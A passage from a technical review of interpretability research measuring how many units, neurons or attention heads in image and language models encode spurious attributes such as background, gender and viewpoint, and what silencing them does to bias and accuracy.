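| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Last layer retrained with balanced classes, nothing silenced | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| Same, with flagged dimensions silenced | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| Same, but using training images to flag dimensions | 78.0% | 58.5% |

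On Waterbirds, retraining alone accounts for about half the improvement. On CelebA, where the spurious attribute is gender, silencing accounts for 29 of the 36 points of improvement. Average accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.6 points on CelebA.

The second and third rows show results after retraining the last layer on the same skewed training images. If the surviving dimensions had still encoded the background or gender clearly, the new layer could have relied on the shortcut again. It mostly did not, so the flagged dimensions probably held most of the information that the shortcut needed. This is better evidence than the Waterbirds channel experiment that the flagged dimensions support the shortcut, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions encode the attribute, because the result is compatible with either 50 or 1,500 flagged dimensions.

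The last row shows how much the choice of images affects the flags. A network makes few mistakes on images it was trained on, so the training set provides little to compare. The validation set in Waterbirds, by contrast, has nearly equal numbers of each bird on water and on land.

Weakening the flagged dimensions without zeroing them did not help. On CelebA, a version of NeuronTune that retrained on half of the validation set reached 87.3% when it multiplied the flagged activations by 0, 71.5% when it multiplied them by 0.2, and 73.0% when it left them unchanged. This makes sense because the last layer can undo a factor of 0.2 by making the weight five times larger. A weak gender signal in a unit is therefore almost as useful to a retrained classifier as a strong one, provided that the noise shrinks with it.

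### Several units for one background

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) studies ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and no deliberately planted backgrounds. Crowd workers judged what individual units respond to in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it, and tends to make its units easier to interpret.

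For each of 232 classes, Singla and Feizi chose the five units in the last hidden layer that added most to the class score, measured as average activation times weight. Five workers looked at the five images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps of the relevant regions, and decided whether the unit responded to the object itself, a separate object (such as the fingers in photographs of plasters) or the background. Singla and Feizi counted the unit as spurious for the class if most of the workers chose a separate object or the background.

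Of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, 160 (14%) were spurious. These came from 93 classes, an average of 1.7 spurious units per class, though all five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". The average is probably too low, because Singla and Feizi examined only the top five units for each class and found more spurious units ranked fourth and fifth than ranked higher.

The 160 pairs do not necessarily involve 160 different units, because one unit can be spurious for several classes. One unit responded to tree branches and was spurious for both titi monkeys and juncos, which are small birds. Another responded to food and was spurious for both plates and ice cream. Each of the 1,000 classes has a top five, and there are only 2,048 units, so the average unit would appear in the top five of 2.4 classes.

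Conversely, several units sometimes respond to the same thing for one class. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) measured this repetition in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, using the same network as Singla and Feizi. For each of a class's top five units, they took the five training images that activated it most. They then counted the images shared by each of the ten pairs of units and added up the counts. The maximum total is 50, since each pair can share up to five images. With about 1,300 images per class, unrelated units would have an expected total of about 0.2 (10 × 25/1,300).

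The three classes with the most repetition had totals of 28, 24 and 24. In two of them, "badger" and "king snake", the repeated feature was the animal itself, so duplication is not limited to spurious attributes. In the third, "groom", four of the five units responded to nearly the same images. Crowd workers labelled three of these four as spurious and one as legitimate, mostly by votes of three to two. Silencing only the three units labelled spurious would leave a near-copy of them active.

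A less extreme example is "barbershop", where three of the top five units responded to shop fronts. These classes are not typical, and two units that share their top five images may respond differently to the other 1,295. Still, these classes show that three or four of the most influential units for a class can encode the same background.

A background can also be missing from a class's top five units. Many of the hummingbirds in ImageNet are at feeders, and the network gives high "hummingbird" scores to pictures that have a feeder or red flowers but no bird. Yet none of its top five units for the class showed the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions along which activations vary most. Each direction is a weighted combination of units, and one of the top five directions for "hummingbird" responded to feeders.

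Either several units each encode a little information about the feeder, or a unit outside the top five encodes it. In both cases, a count based on the top five units would be zero even though the network relies on the feeder.

### Gender and viewpoint in a face-recognition network

The most detailed unit-level results on gender come from a network trained without gender labels. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a 101-layer network trained to recognise 58,020 people from 5.7 million images. Its last hidden layer has 512 units. They tested it on about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people and measured how well each unit separated the faces by identity, gender and viewpoint (how far the face is turned from the camera).

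Gender helps identify a person because it is the same in every photograph of them, so it is not a spurious attribute here. Viewpoint is irrelevant to identity. The study is useful because it counts the units for gender, which becomes spurious when a face network has to classify hair colour.

| Attribute | Units that separate it | Average share of a unit's variance | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
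| Identity | 512 (100%) | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| Gender | 366 (71.5%) | 0.45% | 4.1% |
| Viewpoint | 280 (54.7%) | 0.20% | 1.8% |

The second column counts units whose responses differed significantly, after a correction for testing 512 units. The gender count is probably somewhat high, because the test treats several photographs of the same person as independent. The identity shares are also inflated, because sorting 22,000 images into 3,531 arbitrary groups would account for about 16% of the variance by chance. Neither problem changes the main result, that every unit depends strongly on identity and most depend very weakly on gender.

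If the activations follow bell curves, 0.45% means that the average unit could distinguish men from women with about 53% accuracy in a balanced set, and the best unit with about 58%. Requiring a unit to reach 60% on its own would therefore give a count of zero gender units in this layer, while requiring only a statistically significant difference would give 366.

Parde and colleagues then tested 50 random subsets of the units at each subset size. For identity, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that two photographs of the same person produce more similar activations than two photographs of different people. Chance is 0.5. The AUC was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two.

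Predicting the other attributes took far more units. A linear classifier identified gender with 91.1% accuracy from all 512 units, and its accuracy fell steadily as units were removed. Estimating viewpoint accurately took nearly half the layer's units. The average error was 7.35 degrees with all the units, and estimates were no better than chance with 32.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the k-sparse counts described earlier, because the subsets were random. A subset chosen for gender would do better than a random one of the same size, so the smallest set needed to read gender could be much smaller. Deleting units at random makes gender and viewpoint harder to read long before it does the same to identity. An engineer would want this effect, but it occurs only because each unit encodes gender weakly, and random deletion would have to remove most of the layer to make gender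 unreadable.

Parde and colleagues describe the units as non-redundant because 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size. But their figures for gender suggest considerable overlap. If the units were uncorrelated, the shares of gender information in each one would add up to 512 × 0.45%, or 230%, which is impossible because the total can't exceed 100%. The 91.1% accuracy corresponds to about 64% under the bell-curve assumption, less than a third of that sum. Small correlations add up over hundreds of units, as they did in the artificial layer of 100 noisy units.

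The attributes that the units mix together are easier to separate along the layer's principal components. Parde and colleagues found identity concentrated in roughly the first 150 components and viewpoint in those after about the 200th. Gender was mostly in between, though it was also strong in a few of the first ten. No individual unit lined up with one of these ranges more than with the others. They conclude that it makes little sense to call any unit in this layer a gender unit or a viewpoint unit.

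### Four attention heads in CLIP

The newest evidence for concentration is about attention heads, which are larger than units. An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that gathers information from different patches of the image and outputs a vector of numbers. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) studies a 384-head version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Each head has 64 internal dimensions, so even one head is a group of units.

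The model had to assign 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations. It labelled 78% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of the male doctors. To find the heads responsible, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's output over the photographs of an occupation and compared the average with CLIP's text vectors for the occupation and for words such as "woman" and "man". They selected a head if its average output pointed clearly towards one demographic group and had some connection to the occupation.

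For gender, this procedure selected four heads near the end of the network. To test them, Yasser and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all the images (mean ablation). They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if men and women in the same occupation receive the same mix of predictions and 1 if the predictions depend on gender as strongly as possible. V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42 points. Removing random heads from the same layers did not have this effect.

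Removing four of the 384 heads (1%) eliminated only 5% of the measured gender bias. The other 95% must come from the remaining heads, the feed-forward layers (which the search did not cover), or the text vectors that define the occupations.

Even the 5% may make the result look slightly better than it is. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds for selecting heads and kept the one that reduced V most without lowering accuracy, then used the same images for the final result. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and offer the random heads as a check, but they drew only ten random sets and did no comparable search for the best one. They also warn that removing a head can push predictions towards a different group instead of making them neutral.

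For age, the same procedure found candidate heads, but removing them had weaker and less consistent effects. Yasser and colleagues suggest that the model encodes age more diffusely than gender. There was also less age bias to remove, since only 7 of the 42 occupations differed significantly by age, compared with 19 by gender. The weaker effects could therefore mean that age is spread over many heads, or that the model rarely uses age to choose an occupation.

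## How many neurons in language models encode demographic words and other text shortcuts?

Silencing four attention heads in CLIP removed only about 5% of its gender bias. Studies of language models look at individual neurons, and some report far larger effects from equally small groups.

Gender information in text is factual when a word states the gender, as "she" and "mother" do, and stereotypical when a word only suggests it, as "nurse" does. An engineer who wants to stop a model from associating "nurse" with women has to remove that stereotype while preserving the factual association between "mother" and women.

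### Causal mediation in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced an influential way of measuring a neuron's share of gender bias in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. They studied GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and record y, the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she".
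2. Replace "nurse" with "man" and record the neuron's activation.
3. Return to the "nurse" prompt, but hold the neuron at the activation from step 2. Record the new ratio, y′.

The neuron's indirect effect is y′/y − 1, so if the ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the effect is 25%. Changing more and more of the top-ranked neurons together shows how many are needed to reproduce the effect of changing all the neurons. Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network was responsible for most of the effects.

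The method measures a stereotype by comparing it with a factual gender word. A neuron that responds to "man" because the word is masculine can score highly, so a high score doesn't show that the neuron encodes only the stereotype.

### How many neurons do newer studies select?

Later studies rank neurons in different ways, and most set the selected neurons to zero. Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, ranked neurons in Llama-7B by how much they raise the probability of a gendered word. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 Large that affect masculine words more than feminine ones, or the reverse. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) compared activations on pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic attribute. You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026), in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered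 and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, searched for separate feminine, masculine and neutral neurons. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, asked whether the neurons involved in gender stereotypes are also involved in factual gender.

| Study | Model | Ranking | Neurons selected | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama-7B | Contribution to gendered words, then single removals | 50 | 0.010% |
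| Kavuri and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | Change in gendered words after removal | 1 to 11 per gender | up to 0.006% |
| *Fairness Pruning* | Llama-3.2-1B | Activation difference between paired prompts | up to 40 | up to 0.031% |
| Veloso and Schütze | Llama-3.1-8B | Integrated gradients | 10 or 50 | 0.002% or 0.011% |
| Veloso and Schütze | Olmo-7B | Integrated gradients | 10 or 50 | 0.003% or 0.014% |
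| You, Nikeghbal and Diesner | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Activation difference between kinds of sentence | all that pass three thresholds | usually under 0.5% |

Each share is a fraction of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. For Llama-7B, the total of 483,328 also includes the internal dimensions of the attention heads.

The small percentages are weak evidence that gender is concentrated in a few neurons. In every row but the last, the researchers chose how many neurons to take from the top of a ranking, so 0.01% is the size of the intervention. That figure shows how few neurons can change the output, but not how many others respond to gender.

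### Gender neurons and general neurons

Yu and Ananiadou traced in detail the predictions of "woman" after "The nurse is a" and "man" after "The guard is a". Four of the neurons they found have activations that switch sign between the two sentences. Each promotes one set of words when its activation is positive and suppresses those words when it is negative.

| Neuron in Llama-7B | Words promoted | Activation for "nurse" | Activation for "guard" |
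|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11, feed-forward | herself, woman | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| Layer 14, feed-forward | himself, male | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| Layer 18, attention | himself, gentleman | −0.41 | 0.38 |
| Layer 20, feed-forward | herself, mother | 1.09 | −0.03 |

All four neurons therefore push towards "woman" in one sentence and "man" in the other. The feed-forward neurons in layers 11 and 14 respond at the word "nurse" or "guard". The attention neuron carries the information to the end of the sentence, where it activates later neurons such as the one in layer 20.

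The same ranking also picked out neurons in the first layers that respond to the marker at the start of every text. Yu and Ananiadou call these general neurons. When they zeroed two of them, accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. Both neurons stayed in the top ten when the ranking was averaged over 1,000 sentences.

A neuron that nearly every prediction depends on can therefore score high for gender. To avoid such neurons, Yu and Ananiadou started with 150 top-ranked neurons and excluded those that act at the start marker. They then removed the others one at a time, measured the effect on gender bias and arithmetic, and kept 50. The table compares these 50 with 50 neurons from a similar ranking without these filters.

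| Test of Llama-7B | Original | 50 filtered neurons zeroed | 50 unfiltered neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet score (higher means less bias) | 58.5 | 61.6 | 70.4 |
| WinoGender gap (lower means less bias) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Science questions | 70.7% | 70.5% | 25.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 63.5% | 63.5% | 28.5% |
| Arithmetic | 51.9% | 52.0% | 2.0% |

Zeroing the unfiltered neurons gives better bias scores, but the model then does little better than chance on four-option questions. Zeroing the 50 filtered neurons avoids this damage but closes only 15% of the WinoGender gap.

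### Can one neuron control gender?

Kavuri and colleagues report the largest effects from the fewest neurons. They took 2,000 biographies from occupations they considered stereotypically male, averaged GPT-2 Large's last-layer activations over them, and fed the average back into the model as if it were a word. They then scored each neuron by how much its removal changes the log-probabilities of masculine and feminine words:

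score = Σ over masculine words |Δ log p| − Σ over feminine words |Δ log p|

The highest scores identify the "male" neurons. The same procedure with female-stereotyped occupations and the signs reversed gives the "female" neurons.

The test used Bias in Bios to predict gender, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues used it to predict occupation. It gave GPT-2 a biography and counted the prediction as "male" if masculine words had a higher total next-word probability than feminine words.

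| Neurons zeroed | Men's biographies correct | Women's biographies correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male neuron | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 male neurons | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| 11 male neurons | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female neuron | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 3 female neurons | 96.2% | 4.3% |
| 11 female neurons | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that these neurons represent gender-specific information, but a neuron can have this effect without carrying any information about the person. Suppose the log-odds of "male" are +2 for a typical man's biography and −2 for a typical woman's, and one neuron adds 3 to both. Without that neuron, the log-odds are −1 and −5, so the model classifies both as female. The log-odds still differ by 4, and lowering the decision threshold by 3 would restore the correct answers.

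The ranking makes this explanation plausible. It scores the male neurons using only the male-stereotyped average, so it doesn't measure whether a neuron responds differently to the two kinds of biography. It also passes each layer's output straight to the final vocabulary step, which favours neurons that act directly on the words "he" or "she". The result still shows that a few neurons can control which gendered words GPT-2 produces.

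A second experiment applied the method to hate speech. Zeroing ten "hate" neurons reduced the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences to about 0.0005%. Kavuri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the neurons are strongly tied to hate speech. However, GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, so a uniform guess would give each token a probability of about 0.002%, roughly four times as high. Because zeroing the neurons left the model worse than a uniform guess, it may have disabled general neurons like those in Llama-7B. The experiment did not test ordinary sentences, which could have ruled this out.

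### Neurons that read gender and neurons that write it

You, Nikeghbal and Diesner came closest to a real count, because they set thresholds and accepted however many neurons passed. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on feminine, masculine and neutral versions of sentences, and compared each neuron's activations for one gender g with those for the other two. One of their measures is Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by a typical standard deviation:

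d = (μ_g − μ_rest) / √[(σ²_g + σ²_rest) / 2]

By default, the method selects a neuron only if its d is at least 0.5 and how often it is active differs enough between the two groups. If activations follow bell curves, a neuron that just reaches 0.5 can tell the groups apart with only about 60% accuracy when they are equally common. The method therefore accepts quite weak signals, yet it typically selects under 0.5% of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.5% would be about 2,300 neurons.

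The number also depends heavily on which sentences are used. With the smaller of the two datasets, very few neurons in Llama passed. The published shares of these neurons in four groups of layers were 41.1%, 5.5%, 11.0% and 42.5%. The smallest total that fits all four is 73 neurons, or 0.016% of the neurons in the model.

The paper's main finding is that gender neurons concentrate in the earliest layers. This is clear for Qwen, where the first six of 28 layers contain 78% of the selected neurons on one dataset and 91% on the other. For Llama the figures are 47% and 41%, and on the smaller dataset the last six layers contain slightly more than the first six. The layer percentages may contain an error. For a rival method that selects the same number of neurons in every layer, the paper reports 33.3% in the first six layers of both models, but an even split would put 19% there for Llama and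 21% for Qwen.

Other rankings find gender neurons in different layers. The four sign-switching neurons in Llama-7B are in layers 11 to 20, and the examples that Veloso and Schütze give for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B are in layers 23 to 31. The rankings measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Comparing activations on "policewoman" and "policeman" finds neurons that respond to gendered words in the input, which can happen in early layers. Ranking by the effect on the next word finds neurons that help to produce gendered words, and these tend to come later. An engineer who wants to stop a model from detecting gender needs the input neurons, while one who wants to change the pronouns it produces may do better with the output neurons.

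The evidence that the early neurons affect behaviour is mixed. In a test by You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, each model rewrote sentences in a target gender with the neurons for the other two genders silenced. In Qwen, the share of feminine words in feminine rewrites rose from 7.98% to 8.15%. Llama's largest gain was from 7.55% to 8.44%. The test leaves little room for an effect because feminine rewrites contain few masculine words even without silencing (0.26% of the text in Qwen).

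Changes this small also depend on the thresholds. On the smaller dataset, the default thresholds raised the share of feminine words by 0.07 points, while other settings changed it by −0.22 to +0.08 points. The comparison included two other selection methods but no randomly chosen neurons.

Human ratings give stronger support. Two annotators judged that 85% and 87% of the ordinary rewrites expressed the target gender correctly. With the neurons silenced, those figures rose to 99% and 94%. One annotator also judged that fewer rewrites kept the original meaning after silencing, 86% instead of 93%.

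### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

Veloso and Schütze tested both factual and stereotypical gender, using 6,992 of the 91,490 prompts in their benchmark. One factual prompt is "The woman is nice, isn't", where the expected answer is "she". In one stereotyped prompt, the model has to give the gender of "the nurturing person", and the expected answer is "female".

They first looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that can do a task when everything else is switched off. For each type of prompt, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for naming the gender of stereotyped subjects also preserved 83% of performance on factual nouns such as "sister", compared with 81% for the circuit found with those nouns.

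Prompts with stereotyped subjects and prompts with factual nouns also share individual neurons. Veloso and Schütze ranked neurons by integrated gradients for each type of prompt and compared the top 100. When the task was to name a gender, the two lists shared 57 neurons in Llama and 76 in Olmo. Two random lists of 100 would almost never share any.

Two questions about the same stereotype that call for different kinds of answer share far fewer neurons than the factual and stereotypical versions of one question. For stereotyped subjects, the top-100 lists for answers like "female" and for pronouns like "she" had only nine neurons in common in Llama, making 191 different neurons in total, and 22 in common in Olmo. A top 50 chosen on one kind of question is therefore likely to miss many neurons that matter for another.

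Veloso and Schütze then silenced the top neurons from the stereotyped gender-naming prompts. The table shows the average probability of the expected answer, which is the stereotyped gender in one column and the correct gender in the other.

| Neurons silenced | Llama, stereotyped | Llama, factual | Olmo, stereotyped | Olmo, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 91.5% | 63.7% | 90.1% |
| Top 10, set to zero | 63.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% | 85.5% |
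| Top 50, set to zero | 47.0% | 79.9% | 56.3% | 82.8% |
| Top 10, set to their average | 66.5% | 91.0% | 58.6% | 86.8% |
| Top 50, set to their average | 61.5% | 88.2% | 49.8% | 57.5% |
| 50 random neurons, set to zero | 67.7% | 91.5% | – | – |
| 50 found only with stereotyped prompts, set to zero | 68.0% | 91.8% | – | – |

Zeroing these 50 of Llama's 458,752 feed-forward neurons reduces the stereotyped answer by 20.6 points and the correct one by 11.6. Zeroing 50 random neurons doesn't affect how the model handles gender, so the drops don't come from the model being fragile to the loss of any 50 neurons.

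In Olmo, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowers scores by about seven points on both kinds of prompt. Setting them to their average value lowers scores by 13.9 points on stereotyped prompts and 32.5 on factual ones, so the attempted repair damages factual knowledge more than twice as much as it weakens the stereotype. In Llama, averaging has a smaller effect than zeroing. The choice between zero and mean ablation can therefore change how important the same neurons appear.

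The last row of the table is the best evidence for sharing. Zeroing the neurons that ranked highly only for stereotyped prompts made the stereotyped answer very slightly more likely, whereas it should have weakened the stereotype if stereotypes had their own neurons. However, neurons specific to one type of prompt probably rank lower to begin with, so their small effect may partly reflect a weaker influence on gender in general.

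The probabilities in the table cover only three possible answers: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "person". They add up to 100%, although a model gives much of its probability to other words. When all possible words are counted, Llama gave the expected answer an average probability of only about 10% on the stereotyped gender-naming prompts.

The breakdown also shows that the 20.6-point drop reflects a shift toward the neutral answer rather than the opposite gender. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in Llama raised the neutral answer from 3.4% to 29.2% and lowered the opposite gender from 28.9% to 23.8%. A neutral answer suits a question about a nurturing person, so the shift is an improvement there. With the neutral answer excluded, however, the stereotyped gender's share of the remaining probability fell only from 70% to 66%, a smaller decline than the correct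 gender's fall from 93% to 87% on factual prompts.

### Why a bias benchmark alone would record a success

StereoSet, one of the benchmarks that Veloso and Schütze used, gives the model a sentence with three possible endings: a stereotyped one, an anti-stereotyped one and one that makes no sense. With the top 50 neurons zeroed, the share of examples where Llama preferred the stereotyped ending fell from 65.4% to 60.6%, and the anti-stereotyped share rose from 20.2% to 23.1%. The usual summary score is

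score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where L is the percentage of sensible choices and S is the percentage of stereotyped endings among them. Using each example's preferred ending, the score rises from about 40 to about 46. The change comes from only 104 examples, but anyone who looked only at this score would conclude that the repair worked.

The factual prompts test whether the model still uses "she" for a woman, which none of those sentences do. Llama preferred the correct gender in all 182 cases before the intervention and got 19 wrong afterwards.

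DiFair, another benchmark, includes both sentences with no clue to gender and sentences with a clear one. It measures the gap in probability between the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word, which should be small in the first kind of sentence and large in the second. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in Llama reduced the gap by about two thirds in both, from 6.5 to 2.2 points in neutral sentences and from 45.6 to 15.3 in sentences with a clue. The intervention therefore weakened the model's use of gender in both kinds of sentence, not just its stereotypes.

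Zeroing neurons can also damage a model's grammar. Veloso and Schütze zeroed just five neurons in Olmo and listed its ten most likely next words for prompts such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". Personal pronouns fell from 308 appearances to 130, while base forms of verbs rose from 232 to 344. A test that counts only "he" and "she" would not detect this grammatical shift.

The same problem affects Kavuri and colleagues' results on IndiBias, a set of sentence pairs about stereotypes in India. GPT-2 Large preferred the stereotyped sentence in 61.3% of 561 pairs. Zeroing 11 male neurons lowered the figure to 50.3%, and zeroing 11 female neurons lowered it to 50.1%. Kavuri and colleagues treat 50% as the ideal, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%. The main results include no test of general ability that could show whether zeroing the neurons reduced the bias or damaged the model.

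### Few neurons or shared neurons?

These studies can be read as showing that gender bias depends on a few neurons that an engineer can remove with little loss of performance. Yu and Ananiadou found that high-scoring neurons overlapped across 1,000 sentences about traits, actions, jobs, hobbies and colours. The ten neurons with the highest average scores were among a sentence's top 300 more than 60% of the time. *Fairness Pruning* reports that zeroing five neurons can noticeably alter biased responses in models with one to three billion parameters. Llama-3.2-1B kept 99.49% of its performance on tests of reasoning and general knowledge with 40 neurons zeroed. The paper concludes that bias and capability depend on separable circuits.

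The 99.49% retention of reasoning scores is weaker evidence than it appears. Forty neurons are a tiny part of the model, and in Llama-3.1-8B even 50 random neurons made no difference to gender predictions. Most sets this small would probably leave reasoning scores intact, so the result mainly shows that the 40 include no general neurons. Reasoning tests may also miss the loss of factual gender.

In *Fairness Pruning*, zeroing neurons did not consistently reduce bias either. The paper ranks neurons by the size of their response and ignores its direction, so the ranking mixes neurons that push towards the stereotype with neurons that push against it. If one neuron adds 0.3 to a stereotyped answer and another subtracts 0.4, removing both makes the answer more biased. The paper proposes separating the two types and adjusting them instead of zeroing them all.

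The other reading, which Veloso and Schütze defend, is that the influential neurons encode gender itself, and that the model uses them for both stereotypes and facts. The two readings are partly compatible, since a small group of neurons can have a large effect and still be shared, but they differ on whether some neurons encode only the stereotype. Veloso and Schütze ran the only direct test, and the stereotype-only neurons had almost no effect, so the current evidence favours sharing. However, that test covered one model, one ranking and only English. The filtered neurons in Llama-7B could still be an exception, because Yu and Ananiadou checked them against arithmetic and general knowledge but not factual gender.

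### What carries over to classifiers?

All of these experiments used generative models, which have to produce gendered words, whereas a classifier that assigns occupations to biographies only has to read them. The classifier doesn't need a neuron that makes "she" the next word, so the results from GPT-2 Large may not apply to it. Neurons that recognise gendered words in the input are more relevant, especially when engineers fine-tune the classifier from a language model that already has them.

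The overlap between stereotypes and facts also matters less in such a classifier. Gender is a spurious clue to occupation whether a biography says "she" or just sounds feminine, so an engineer could remove a neuron that encodes both without harm. Removing a neuron would be harmful if it encoded both gender and real evidence about the job. None of the studies above measured that overlap, although other researchers have examined it on Bias in Bios by removing sparse features instead of neurons.

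The warning about general neurons applies to classifiers too. A neuron that every prediction depends on can rank highly for any attribute, so checking accuracy on unrelated inputs is as necessary for a classifier as it was for Llama-7B.

Text classifiers also learn shortcuts unrelated to demographics, like the word "nobody" in the model that Mu and Andreas studied. A detector of AI-written text can learn the subject matter and style of its training texts instead of the difference between human and machine writing, and then fail on texts from other sources. To reduce this dependence, Borile and Abrate (2025) suppressed neurons tied to domain and style in a fine-tuned detector.

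Domain is easier to treat as spurious than style. Whether a text is about medicine or sport shouldn't affect whether it is classified as machine-written, but style is part of what distinguishes machine writing from human writing. A neuron that responds to formal prose could be a shortcut on one collection of texts and useful evidence on another, so we can't decide whether to remove it from its activations alone.

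## How much accuracy remains when top-ranked units are kept or removed?

Suppressing neurons in a text detector shows how much accuracy the detector loses without them, but not how accurate it could be with those neurons alone. Testing the same units both ways, by removing them and by keeping only them, shows whether they are necessary, sufficient, both or neither.

Researchers can run the keep test in two ways. They can leave the rest of the classifier unchanged, so that most of its inputs become zeros or averages, and measure how well it works with only the kept units. Or they can train a new probe on the kept units to measure how much information those units carry, which usually gives a higher accuracy.

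Few studies test both keeping and removing the top-ranked units for the same property. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) tests both on the channels that matter most to a type of scene. Shilov and colleagues do so for the six Llama-3.1-8B neurons that make the model follow "an" with a vowel, and *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) does so for hidden dimensions that distinguish AI-written text from human writing.

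| Study and property | Units in total | Units selected | All units | Only the selected | Without the selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, ski resorts | 512 channels | 20 | 81.4% | 77.7% | 53.5% |
| Bau and colleagues, average of 365 scene types | 512 channels | 20 per type | – | 3.6 points below all units | 53.0% |
| Shilov and colleagues, vowel after "an" | 86,016 neurons | 6 | 57% | shifts by 8 points | shifts by 42 points |
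| Blicharz and Grunwald, AI authorship | 9,216 hidden dimensions | 45–62 kept, 53–92 removed | 90.5–98.8% | 86.5–97.2% | 89.4–98.8% |

The third row gives the average probability of the model's preferred next word, not accuracy. The keep test in that row also retained four neurons that are important for many kinds of prompts.

None of these properties is spurious. "Ski resort" and "AI-written" are the labels themselves, and the vowel after "an" is a rule of grammar. Islam and colleagues ran both tests on channels for texture, which can be spurious, but they measured segmentation instead of classification. The results are still relevant because a network can detect snow or water in the same way whether that feature defines the class or only occurs with it.

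### Twenty channels for ski resorts

Bau and colleagues studied a VGG-16 trained on photographs of 365 types of scene. They removed each of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer one at a time and ranked the channels by how much "ski resort" accuracy fell on training images. They then tested groups of channels on new images, without retraining. They measured accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, weighting the two equally, so chance is 50%. An earlier paper, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), had also measured damage class by class, since a channel can be important to one class without much affecting average accuracy.

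The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 gave 77.7%. If the channels were interchangeable, keeping 492 would work at least as well as keeping 20. This is strong evidence that the existing classifier depends on a small group of channels for this class. The averages over all 365 classes show the same pattern.

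Removing the 20 channels reduced accuracy across all scene types only from 53.3% to 52.6%, which Bau and colleagues describe as hardly any effect. But ski resorts make up one in 365 test images, so failing on every one of them would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. At least 0.4 points of the drop must come from other classes. Summed over those classes, the loss is about 155 points of class accuracy, enough for four other snowy scenes to lose nearly 40 points each. The average doesn't show whether the loss was spread over many classes or concentrated in a few similar scenes. An engineer who removes background channels should therefore check every class, for the same reason that researchers measure worst-group accuracy.

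Removing units has larger side effects when more units are removed and when the units for different concepts overlap more. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's hidden dimensions most active for positive film reviews with the 30% most active for negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, compared with at most 30% by chance. Masking the top dimensions for one concept also reduced performance on other concepts with all three ranking methods they used.

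Results for neurons are more encouraging in newer language models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they zeroed the feed-forward neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The resulting accuracy loss exceeded the loss from zeroing the same number of random neurons by about 51% of the original accuracy, and it was far larger on the neurons' own task than on the other five. When they instead removed whole attention heads and feed-forward layers chosen by one ranking method, the damage to the components' own task was almost the same as the damage to the others. Tests on large components can therefore miss task specificity at the neuron level.

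### Top, random and bottom neurons in early language models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ran keep tests on recurrent networks, the usual design for language before transformers. They trained a linear probe to predict grammatical properties from a network's hidden dimensions and ranked the dimensions by the probe's weights. The table gives their results for English parts of speech in a translation network with about 2,000 dimensions.

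| Dimensions kept | Original probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
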